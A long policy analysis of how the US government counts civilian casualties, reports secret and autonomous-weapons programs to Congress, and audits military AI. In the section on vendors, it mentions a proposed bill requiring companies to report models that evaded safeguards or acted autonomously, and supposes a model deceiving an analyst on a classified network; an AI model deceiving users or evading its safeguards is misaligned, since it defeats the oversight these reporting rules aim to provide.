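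Nobody outside the government could check these figures against a specific strike. If an investigator concluded that a strike on a village in Yemen had killed 12 civilians, the government might have counted all 12, classed them as fighters, or decided that another country's aircraft had dropped the bomb. A range of 64 to 116 is consistent with each possibility. ODNI explained only in general terms why its figures differed from outside ones and did not address specific incidents. The Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) pointed out that ODNI did not name the countries either. Micah Zenko, in *Questioning Obama’s Drone Deaths Data*, had to presume that the count combined CIA and military strikes.

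The single range also hid any trend. In May 2013 Obama adopted a stricter standard, requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and yearly figures could have shown whether deaths fell afterward. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) covered a single year, with 53 strikes, but readers could compare that number only with an average of about 68 a year for the earlier period, not with the 2015 total.

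### From an executive order to a yearly list

Obama signed Executive Order 13732 on the day of the first release. The order required the military to investigate reports of civilian deaths and consider evidence from outside groups, and it required ODNI to publish the totals every year. In March 2019, President Trump revoked the publication requirement but left the rest of the order in place. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*, Congress put a similar requirement into law that December and also required the government to explain any discrepancy with outside estimates. That law ran until 2022.

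Congress had meanwhile created its own report. Section 1057 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018 requires the Pentagon to report by May 1 each year on civilians killed or injured in its operations during the previous year. Later laws also require the Pentagon to list each strike that it reasonably suspects of harming civilians, with the date and location, and to say whether it interviewed witnesses or visited the site.

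One entry in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) shows how much an itemized report can reveal while still keeping a secret. In February 2024, a child died and two others were injured in Syria at a place listed only as "Classified Range". The entry gives the date, the nearest city, the fact that the accident happened on a weapons range rather than in combat, and the investigators' recommendation of a fence.

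The Section 1057 report covers only weapons that US forces operate, so it leaves out CIA strikes, unlike the ODNI totals, which included every agency. It also leaves out deaths caused by partner forces on joint raids. Anna Zahn, Emily Tripp and colleagues (2024), writing for Airwars, a London-based group that monitors air strikes, found two cases in Yemen in 2022 in which local sources blamed US drones for civilian casualties. The Pentagon's report for that year did not mention strikes against al-Qaeda in Yemen. Some allies publish less. As of mid-2021, France had not admitted to killing any civilians in almost seven years of strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to Airwars' *Pentagon annual report declares 85 civilian deaths in recent US actions* (2021).

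### Official and outside counts

| Strikes covered | Deaths the US government accepted | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015, outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria | 64–116 | Just over 200 to just over 900, several groups |
| 2019, Iraq and Syria | 22 | 460–1,100, Airwars |
| 2020, all countries | 23 | At least 102, Airwars and the United Nations |
| 2022, all countries | 0 | No total; Airwars referred 12 incidents |
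| 2025, Yemen | 153 | At least 224, Airwars |

The columns do not cover exactly the same strikes. Airwars' 2019 figure, which Common Dreams (2020) reported, includes strikes by American allies. Most of the 102 deaths in 2020 come from a UN count for Afghanistan that attributes 89 deaths to all foreign forces, although Americans made up the great majority of those forces. These differences could explain part of the gaps, but hardly a ratio of more than 20 to one in 2019.

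The two sides also count in opposite directions. Airwars starts with reports of deaths from local news, residents' Facebook pages, videos and other monitoring groups, then looks for a strike that could have caused them. It grades each incident using the categories in its *Methodology*. "Confirmed" means that a military has accepted responsibility. "Fair" requires at least two credible sources and a likely or confirmed strike nearby on that date. An incident is "weak" if it has one source, "contested" if accounts conflict over who was responsible or whether anyone was harmed, and "discounted" if the evidence shows that the dead were combatants or that somebody else killed them.

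To assess a report of civilian harm, a US military team first needs a date, a time and a specific location, and then searches the military's own records for a matching US operation. If it finds none, it may recommend closing the case. Otherwise, it assesses whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians, a test that has replaced the older label "credible". The assessment excludes people who had lost their legal protection by taking part in the fighting. In 2024, US Africa Command closed five reports without accepting responsibility, four of them after finding no matching strike.

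The military has flight records and video that Airwars lacks, so its failure to match a reported incident to a strike can be strong evidence that the Americans were not responsible, but it can also be a mistake. In June 2018, a series of strikes on the Syrian village of Helo killed at least ten children and two women, according to local reports. The US command rejected the claim because it had no record of strikes in the area. Human Rights Watch then interviewed witnesses and examined satellite images of the craters, and the command reopened the case. It accepted 12 deaths in a report published almost six years after the strikes.

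Yearly totals are therefore provisional. The Pentagon's reports on 2022 and 2025 together added 25 deaths from strikes in 2018, including those in Helo. The reports gave a date and place for each, so outsiders could match them to existing claims. The same details can also show that an official count is too high. After the Pentagon published its report on 2020, Airwars noticed that the Pentagon had accepted blame for strikes by Britain, Australia and other allies, and the department had to correct the report in an addendum (2021).

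The Pentagon gives much less detail about claims it rejects. In its report on 2022, it wrote that it had assessed and dismissed 14 claims from Iraq and Syria, but it gave no dates or locations. Airwars asked which of its own cases were among them and received a list of 12 codes, which it could use to look up the military's reasons in two earlier press releases. In some cases the military had found no strike at that time, and in others it insisted that only legitimate targets had died. For several joint raids with Kurdish forces, including one in which two children reportedly died, the command replied that the matter might belong to a different command, which it did not name. That may be correct, but it means that the deaths may never be counted.

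### What the assessment files changed

After a long effort, the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the US military's internal assessments of civilian casualty claims in Iraq and Syria, and it published its findings in December 2021. Its reporters also visited many of the strike sites. The files described mistaken identifications, faulty intelligence and claims that officials had dismissed after little investigation. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing. Until then, outsiders had known how many claims the US-led coalition rejected but had seldom known the reasons.

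The files also let Airwars examine how the military had treated its evidence. The coalition often asked Airwars for details of alleged incidents. Airwars selected 91 such requests from December 2016 to October 2017 and could match 70 to files that the Times had published. The coalition had accepted responsibility in three of the 70 and judged the other 67 "non-credible" (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). This is not a rejection rate for all claims, because Airwars chose the sample and a request for more details probably meant that a claim was thin to begin with. The result does suggest that sending the military more information seldom changed the outcome.

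In its report on 2020, Airwars had already used totals to warn that official admissions of civilian harm had dropped by 80% during the last big campaign against the Islamic State group in Syria. It took the drop as a sign that commanders were losing interest. According to Airwars' *Annual Report 2021* (2022), the Pentagon ignored the warning until the Times investigations appeared. In January 2022, about six weeks after the Times published its files, the defense secretary ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. The Times was not the only cause, since the plan also drew on nine official and commissioned studies going back to 2013, but Airwars had published totals for years without such a response.

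The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, released in August 2022, listed 133 actions. It called for the military to hire specialists in every major command, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and build a single database of civilian harm with standard incident reports. The database mattered most for the yearly casualty total because each command had kept its own records.

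### The count after the cuts

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the military had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. That month the Army secretary and the acting policy chief separately proposed eliminating or drastically shrinking the new center. As of April 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision, but commands had already acted as though the program was over. The Army stopped paying for the database, which was due to start operating on October 1, 2025. The center's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), and the ten-person team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, shrank to one.

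The inspector general concluded that the department might be violating its own civilian casualty policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. The policy chief did not agree that a plan to ensure compliance was necessary and said reviews were under way. The Joint Staff maintained that commands were still meeting their legal duties, but the inspector general said the Joint Staff offered no new evidence.

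The yearly report still comes out, though the latest, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), reached Congress in August, three months late. It acknowledges that three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. The report for 2024 listed two deaths. The official figure is also closer to outside counts than in earlier years. The Yemen Data Project counted 238 deaths in the campaign, and Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) found 213 over a longer period that began in December 2023. Better assessments may have little to do with this, because 148 of the 153 deaths occurred in two strikes, on a fuel port and a migrant detention center, that journalists and human rights groups had already covered heavily.

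Readers can spot a mistake in the official figures only because the entries are itemized. For the detention center, the table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, but the paragraph below it reverses the two numbers. If the paragraph were right, the total would be 132 deaths, not 153. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) uses the table's figures, as does Senator Reed's office's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, so the paragraph is probably wrong.

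Open cases are harder to follow. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon said it was assessing eight claims of civilian harm in Yemen during 2024. Its 2026 report gave no outcome for them, though it mentioned 15 Yemen incidents still under assessment. The eight may be among the 15, or Central Command may have closed them. If each claim had a permanent case number, readers could tell which had happened.

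The report also puts civilian deaths at zero for the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which killed more than 120 people in 2025, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", and the Pentagon refers readers to its legal manual for the difference between civilians and combatants. The count of zero depends entirely on that classification. The law that lapsed in 2022 also required an estimate of combatant deaths, so if it still applied, the report would probably have had to count the people on the boats as either civilians or combatants.

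The 2026 total will be even harder to interpret. In May, the head of Central Command told senators that it had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there. A death enters the official total only after somebody has assessed it, so cutting the number of assessors lowers the total, at least for a few years, regardless of how many civilians are killed. The report on 2026 is due on May 1, 2027. If it gives a low total for Iran, readers will need to know how many claims the command received and how many it had finished assessing.

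### Whether AI contributed

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have said the military used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system, which has Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That same day, February 28, a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

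Many critics immediately suspected that AI was to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who compile target lists years in advance. According to later reporting, an analyst had noted changes at the site long before the strike, but the note went unseen because targeting systems did not share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN account that officials ignored warnings in the targeting software that the intelligence was out of date.

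These accounts are compatible and leave AI's role open. People put the school on a list, but software may have moved it higher or helped planners work through the list too fast to check each entry. Reporters learned this much only because they had sources who knew about that one strike. If the Pentagon lists Minab in next year's report in its usual format, the entry will have a date, a location, the word "Air" and two numbers.

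A civilian casualty total depends on both the number of strikes and how careful each one was, and AI can change both. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and kills one civilian for every ten strikes, or 100 people. With AI it finds targets faster and carries out 3,000 strikes, but kills only one civilian for every 20. The total rises to 150, although the average number of civilians killed per strike has halved. A critic could blame AI for the extra 50 deaths, and the military could credit it with greater precision, using the same correct figures.

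To separate these effects, the military would need a field in every strike record for what AI did. A yes-or-no field would soon be useless, since almost every strike may pass through Maven at some point. The field should distinguish between nominating a target, ranking it, identifying it in an image, choosing the weapon and estimating how many civilians were present. The record should also include the system's version and the date of the newest intelligence that a person had checked. For Minab, that date might be more informative than anything about the software. The military's rules already list documenting the causes of harm as a purpose of every assessment, so assessors could start recording AI's role without a new law.

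The field also has to cover strikes that harmed nobody, so that a rate can be calculated. The Pentagon could then report, for example, that civilians were harmed in 12 of 400 strikes on AI-nominated targets (3%) and in 15 of 600 other strikes (2.5%). Commanders might use AI mostly for the most rushed targets, so the comparison would need care. But it would reveal no location or system name, and an inspector general could check it against the strike records.

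The military's released figures on AI and civilian protection measure speed. The Center of Excellence developed a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyze where civilians are, and in an Army exercise it cut the time needed for an assessment by 97%. The center's account does not include an accuracy rate for those assessments. The framework that Trump rescinded in June 2026 had barred agencies from relying on AI for casualty estimates without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. Congress receives separate reports on autonomous weapons, which cover approval and deployment but not the deaths the weapons cause.

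## Secret reports to Congress on classified programs and autonomous weapons

The older American way to oversee secret government programs is an itemized report to Congress, which gives a few legislators the purpose and cost of each program. They can ask about any single program, which isn't possible when a report gives only totals. But they have to keep what they learn secret, often from their colleagues and sometimes from their own staff.

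### The list of special access programs

Special access programs have their own reporting law, section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1987. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees and then wait 30 days before starting such a program. The law defines these committees as the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses, plus the defense subcommittee of each Appropriations committee. It does not specify how much information the notice must contain.

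As written, the law also calls for two yearly reports to the same committees. In February the Pentagon explains why it gave each new program special access status, what the program will cost and which existing programs have a similar technology or mission. In March it reports the total amount requested for all special access programs, with an entry for each that gives a brief description, the main milestones, the cost in every past year and estimates for the next several years. A committee member can check that the entries add up to the total, notice that a program's estimated cost has doubled in a year, or ask why two programs are building the same thing.

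The defense secretary can omit information from these reports, one program at a time, after deciding that including it would "adversely affect the national security". The secretary must then give that information, and the reasons for omitting it, to the chair and ranking minority member of each committee, at most 12 people in all. The Pentagon calls these programs "waived". The waiver can apply to the yearly total as well as to the program's entry, so a committee member who added up the list might not find a gap.

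Both yearly reports may have lapsed. According to a note in the Code, a 2016 law ended the requirement to submit them on December 31, 2021. The 30-day notice survived, as did a rule that the Pentagon must tell the committees 14 days before it declassifies anything about a program. Congress may have revived the yearly reports in another law, or the Pentagon may still send them out of habit, but outsiders can't easily tell because the reports are secret. Departments outside the Pentagon owe a similar yearly report under the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*.

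Even a complete list of programs would reveal little about their use of AI. The required reports cover cost and milestones, so the report on a ten-year-old program that started using a commercial model to choose targets might show only a slightly higher budget. Different committees also see different programs. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained that "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs impede its oversight. The defense committees have let Intelligence Committee members learn about selected military programs, one at a time.

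### Covert action and the eight members

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad in which the US government hides its role. The president must approve each one in writing, in what is called a finding, and under 50 U.S.C. 3093 must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only the Gang of Eight: the party leaders in both houses and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee.

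Since 2010, the president has had to open the finding to all committee members within 180 days or explain why secrecy is still essential, and another explanation extends this restriction by another 180 days. The limit is therefore weaker than *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) suggests when it describes the restriction as lasting for a bounded period.

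The law on covert action also exempts traditional military activities, which matters for AI because the armed forces run many cyber operations. Malik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon reports those operations to the defense committees in quarterly briefings, but must notify the same committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person. They argue that a quarterly aggregate cannot reveal the decision to deploy any one autonomous system. This is slightly overstated, since the law calls for briefings on "all" offensive cyber operations and an officer could go through them one by one. But the committees could still hear about an operation three months late, and the same AI-driven attack would be reported to different committees depending on whether the military or the CIA ran it.

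### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without court orders when it suspected one party of links to al-Qaeda, and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. Three weeks later the administration briefed the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. In a joint 2009 report, five inspectors general counted about 49 briefings for legislators and their staff up to January 2007, only 17 of them before the New York Times revealed the program in December 2005.

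In January 2006, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service doubted that the administration could limit the briefings in this way. The analyst argued that intercepting messages is intelligence collection rather than covert action, so the exception that allows briefing only eight members did not obviously apply. The administration maintained that its briefings were lawful.

The few legislators who knew about the program could not consult lawyers, technical experts or most of their colleagues. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He sealed a copy in the committee's safe, and the program continued. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, later told the inspectors general that no legislator at the briefings had ever suggested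 stopping it. Both accounts can be true, and together they show how easily officials can take silence for approval.

In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the program as lawful, and the White House called in the congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Several Democrats who attended denied this, and because the meeting was secret, nobody else could tell who was right.

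The administration moved the surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in January 2007, a little over a year after the newspaper story. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which gave much of the program a legal basis and protected the phone companies from lawsuits. Legislators who had learned of the program in 2001 took part in those debates, which were possible only because a newspaper had reported on the program.

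### The CIA's detention program

The CIA began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques in August 2002, when interrogators waterboarded a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, at least 83 times. The agency told the leaders of the intelligence committees about the techniques that September. Accounts of exactly what it told them still conflict. Nancy Pelosi, then the ranking Democrat on the House committee, has said that officials described waterboarding as lawful but did not say it was already in use.

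Most of the later record comes from a study by the Senate intelligence committee, which published a summary in December 2014 after examining more than six million pages of CIA documents. Bob Graham, the committee's chairman in 2002, asked for more information, but the CIA did not provide it and noted internally that Graham would soon leave the committee. The CIA did not brief the other members until September 6, 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody.

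One of the informed legislators did object in writing. In February 2003 Jane Harman, who had succeeded Pelosi on the House committee, advised the CIA not to destroy its videotapes of interrogations. CIA officers destroyed them in November 2005, and the public learned of it two years later from the New York Times.

The study also describes a secret briefing in which the CIA gave Congress a false total, saying that it had held fewer than 100 people. According to an officer's email from January 2009, Hayden, by then the CIA director, had said to keep the number at 98 and to pick whatever date would produce it. The committee counted 119, more than a fifth higher. The CIA and the committee's Republican minority disputed many of the study's conclusions, including its finding that the program had produced little useful intelligence. But an itemized list of detainees, with names and dates, would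 have made the false total much harder to maintain.

In both episodes the small briefings protected the executive more than they restrained it, because officials could later say that Congress had known. The full committee was much more effective once it had staff, documents and several years. In 2015 Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. But the committee could write the study only because the program was already public.

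### The public total for intelligence spending

The government publishes totals for intelligence spending but keeps the amounts for individual programs secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) records that on June 4, 2025, the director of national intelligence disclosed a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026. That program funds the CIA, the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, while the Pentagon publishes a separate total for intelligence that mainly serves military units. The amounts for individual programs are in a classified annex that has the force of law. Any senator can read the annex under the committee's rules, so access extends well beyond the Gang of Eight.

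The committee's 2026 report gives the fiscal 2027 request as $81.9 billion, the same figure as the previous year's report. The administration may have requested the same amount two years in a row, which would be a cut after inflation, or the committee's staff may have updated the date but not the figure. The report gives only a total, with no breakdown, so readers can't tell which happened.

Cleared readers also have trouble with the numbers. The House intelligence committee complained in its fiscal 2027 bill that a "significant" amount of funding does not appear in the budget documents agencies send it, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The committee did not publish the amount. The 18 agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one has ever received a clean opinion, meaning its auditors found the statements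 reliable. The bill would require a full and accurate cost for every program. It would also "significantly" increase spending on frontier AI models for intelligence and cyber missions, but the public version gives no figure.

Members who read the annex can propose changes to it, which neither Rockefeller nor Harman could do alone for the programs that worried them, but the majority can refuse to consider those changes. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden offered two amendments about secret activities that troubled him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had filed them too late, and the committee upheld the ruling by nine votes to eight, along party lines. Wyden says that he filed them five days before the meeting and was not allowed to discuss the activities. He could not recall the committee refusing to consider an annex amendment in his more than 25 years as a member. He and Senator Martin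 Heinrich voted against the bill and published their reasons, from which the public can learn only that something in the annex alarmed them.

### Lists of autonomous weapons

Congress's most specific reporting rules on military AI cover autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile that locks on after launch, engages only targets that an operator has selected. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials must review it again before the military fields it. The Pentagon has said little publicly about which weapons have gone through these reviews or what the results were, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress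 to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024).

Section 1066 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report to the defense committees until the end of 2029. The full text is in AGORA's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, part of a database of AI laws run by a Georgetown University research group. Each report must contain four lists of lethal autonomous weapons:

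- those that senior officials have approved, with dates
- those that received a waiver of the review, with dates
- those still under review
- those that officials reviewed and did not approve

Most public counts of AI leave out systems that were refused approval. With this report, a committee could see whether the review ever stops a weapon. If the Pentagon had approved 14 weapons and rejected none, members could ask whether the reviewers were lenient or the services had withdrawn doubtful weapons before a decision. The lists could also provide four public totals with almost no extra work.

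The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Congress did not require anyone to post it publicly, and the Pentagon could put the names of all the weapons in the annex. The first report was due on December 31, 2025, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has sent it. The next is due on December 31, 2026. The secretary decides which earlier period the first report covers, and the choice of dates can change a count, as with the CIA's figure of 98 detainees.

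Congress tightened the rules a year later in section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The yearly lists must now also include weapons for which the Pentagon waived a legal review. The committees will therefore receive the same waivers twice, in separate notices and in the yearly list, and staff can compare them. There was no second record to compare with the Pentagon's report of zero AI waivers under M-24-10.

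A system can still fall outside the lists because of how it is defined. If AI software proposes a thousand targets in a day and an officer approves each one in a few seconds, the missiles fired at those targets count as semi-autonomous and the software does not count as a weapon. Maven, which reportedly did something close to this in Iran, would not need an entry. The title of section 1066 also mentions "deployment", but none of its four lists includes where the military has used a weapon, how often, or with what result.

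The definitions may soon change. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the update to come soon and possibly be radical. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Congress's reporting rules already cover "any successor" directive. But if the new directive sends fewer weapons to senior officials for review, the lists will get shorter and waivers will fall even as the arsenal grows. Yearly revisions could also make each list hard to compare with the last.

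The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### Other AI, and who writes the reports

The fiscal 2026 defense act deals with other military AI mainly through internal rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a Pentagon team must write common standards for testing AI models. Intelligence agencies must separately set testing policies covering safety, lawfulness and other qualities of publicly available models in classified settings. These provisions could produce the measurements a useful report would need.

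The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved 14 to 3 in May 2026, goes further on reporting. It would require the director of national intelligence to describe how the intelligence agencies use AI in the lethal targeting cycle, and to make them label AI outputs that inform such targeting. It would also require recurring reports on any "novel" use of AI before the agencies deploy it. Reporting before deployment is the right timing, and much earlier than the CIA told anyone about waterboarding, but agencies could avoid the report by treating a new use as an extension of an old one. Labels would be more dependable than judgments about novelty, and an inspector could later use them to count how many target files contained AI output.

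These reports would add to the many that Congress already requires from the Pentagon. The number rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. The department now drafts some of its reports to Congress with AI. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in June 2026 that he could load the relevant papers into a model and get a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official has called an AI-written report his team's best in five years.

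There is a reasonable case for this, since many required reports are routine and a team that spends 195 fewer hours on prose could use some of that time to check facts. But staff also spend time on a report asking program offices for missing data and arguing about discrepancies, and a model that works from papers already in hand does neither. It would have summarized the FBI's database of national security letters fluently and reported the same wrong total. Neither official gave an error rate for the drafts. As a simple safeguard, an official could certify which numbers in a report someone had traced back to the underlying records.

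### What the companies can see

The eight vendors on the Pentagon's classified networks could keep a second count of AI use only if they can see that use, and outsiders know little about whether they can. That probably depends on who hosts each model. A company that hands over a copy to run on government servers may see nothing afterward. One that hosts the model in its own secret-level cloud, with cleared engineers to maintain it, could at least measure how much computing the model uses, and might be able to count prompts if its contract allows. Neither measure would show whether an officer was summarizing a memo or ranking targets.

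The government's efforts to limit vendors' control may also limit what vendors can see. NSPM-11's rule that vendors must not be able to disable or alter an AI system is a sensible precaution in wartime. It does not forbid a company to monitor its model, but the easiest way to guarantee that a vendor cannot interfere is to cut off its access, which would also end its monitoring.

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, relies on companies knowing a lot about their own models and security. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights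 (the numbers that make up a trained model), and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody had asked for. They would report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days of concluding that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

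These duties would help the Pentagon find flaws in the models it uses, because a company that serves millions of other customers may notice them long before a classified user does. They would do less for Congress, since the companies would report to the Pentagon. A company also cannot report what its model did on a network it cannot see, so if a model deceived an analyst on a top secret system, the seven-day reporting period might never begin.

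Legislators who ask the companies directly now face another obstacle. On November 20, 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the administration about any inquiry from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Contractors who disobey could lose their contracts and future federal work. The White House says the order protects the executive from committees that harass private companies, and presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege in disputes with Congress. The Democrats who take over the committees in January can issue subpoenas and go to court, but such cases are slow. For now, a vendor that gave Congress its own count of classified use could be putting its federal work at risk.

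### Legislators abroad

Other democracies let some legislators see secret material but often bar them from information about operations still under way. Malik and colleagues, writing in October 2026, looked for a legislature that could receive a notice within 72 hours of a government authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would confirm that officials had reviewed the weapon's legality and proportionality, and would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects. Five of the six oversight bodies they scored had legal access to classified material, but the same laws often exclude current and planned operations, which the notice would cover.

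| Country | Overseer | Obstacle to a notice about a current operation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Intelligence committees of Congress | None for covert action; military operations go elsewhere |
| United Kingdom | Intelligence and Security Committee | Committee and prime minister must agree that the operation is over |
| Australia | Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Law excludes particular operations, past, present or planned |
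| France | Parliamentary delegation for intelligence | Law excludes current operations and the government's instructions for them |
| Germany | Parliamentary oversight panel | No authority over the military's cyber forces; government may refuse some information |
| India | Standing Committee on Defence | No legal right to classified briefings |
| Canada | Committee of parliamentarians on national security | Minister may block a review while the operation lasts |

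Canada was not among the six, but Malik and colleagues discuss it as a possible model. A Canadian minister can block the committee from reviewing a current operation only after deciding that the review would cause harm. The minister must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Germany is a less clear case. Its panel oversees three intelligence services, one of them military, so an attack by the armed forces' cyber units would fall outside its remit whether or not it was secret. For the services the panel oversees, the government can withhold matters at the core of its own decision-making.

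The researchers read the laws themselves and, as a check, had three separate copies of a language model read them too. In all three of the model's readings, only the American committees could receive such a notice, and Germany was a partial case. This is weak confirmation, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The German and French readings would benefit from a specialist's review. The laws also govern what overseers can demand, but a government may brief them voluntarily.

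Malik and colleagues propose that overseers receive the authorization record within 72 hours, though a minister could postpone their detailed review until the operation ended, as in Canada. The committee could privately question the officials who had reviewed the weapon, on the theory that consistent false testimony is harder to produce than a false written summary. Malik and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this theory in secret oversight. Political scientists have long found that legislators prefer to wait for complaints, because routine inspection takes time and wins few votes. The American episodes support part of the proposal. Rockefeller's dated letter, kept in a committee's safe, did not stop the NSA program in 2003, but when the program became public, the letter proved what he had known and objected to.

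## Inspector general and GAO reviews of military AI

Inspectors general and GAO do the routine inspections that legislators tend to put off. Since 2020, they have reviewed AI at the Pentagon, the NSA and the FBI about ten times. They have published much about who manages military AI and how well those offices keep records, but very little about whether the systems work.

### Counting the Pentagon's AI

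In 2020 the DoD Inspector General recommended that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then led the Pentagon's AI work, adopt a standard definition of AI and keep a central repository of projects. The auditors also found weak passwords and computers that did not lock when idle, problems that would not have shown up in a count of projects.

Congress also wanted an inventory, and the center delivered the first one in April 2021. It listed more than 685 projects, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Invests in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) gives 215 for the Navy, 80 for the Air Force, 33 for the Marine Corps and about 125 for other defense organizations, which leaves roughly 230 for the Army. Procurement money, which buys finished equipment, paid for only about 39 of the Navy's projects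 and eight in the other defense organizations.

The inventory left out classified projects. It also left out anything the Pentagon paid for from its operations and maintenance accounts, which cover running costs such as software subscriptions, because the department could not yet track AI spending in that much detail. This second gap probably exaggerated the tilt toward research, because the list would have included laboratory experiments but not tools that commands already used every day and paid for from their ordinary budgets.

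In its March 2022 review, GAO also found that the Pentagon had no overall plan for completing the inventory. Officials said later phases would deal with the missing classified work, and the department agreed to all seven of GAO's recommendations. GAO eventually closed the inventory recommendation on the basis of a plan, a roadmap for tracking AI investments that the Pentagon sent to the White House budget office. The department was still compiling its list of AI uses when it reported zero waivers around the end of 2024.

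The Pentagon had a classified list of its AI systems by the time of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how agencies buy AI. GAO staff went through the list with Pentagon officials and picked four systems to study, along with nine from civilian agencies. They analyzed 44 contracts and agreements behind the 13 systems and interviewed the officials responsible. GAO could start from public inventories and news reports for the civilian systems, but it needed the department's own list for the Pentagon's. It chose systems for variety, not at random, so the four Pentagon systems cannot be taken as representative of the rest.

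| When | Unit | Number | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | AI projects | More than 685 | Classified projects; operations and maintenance spending |
| During GAO's 2024–26 review | AI-related activities | Over 200 | Unknown |
| February 2026 | AI use cases | 378 | Uses not yet reported |

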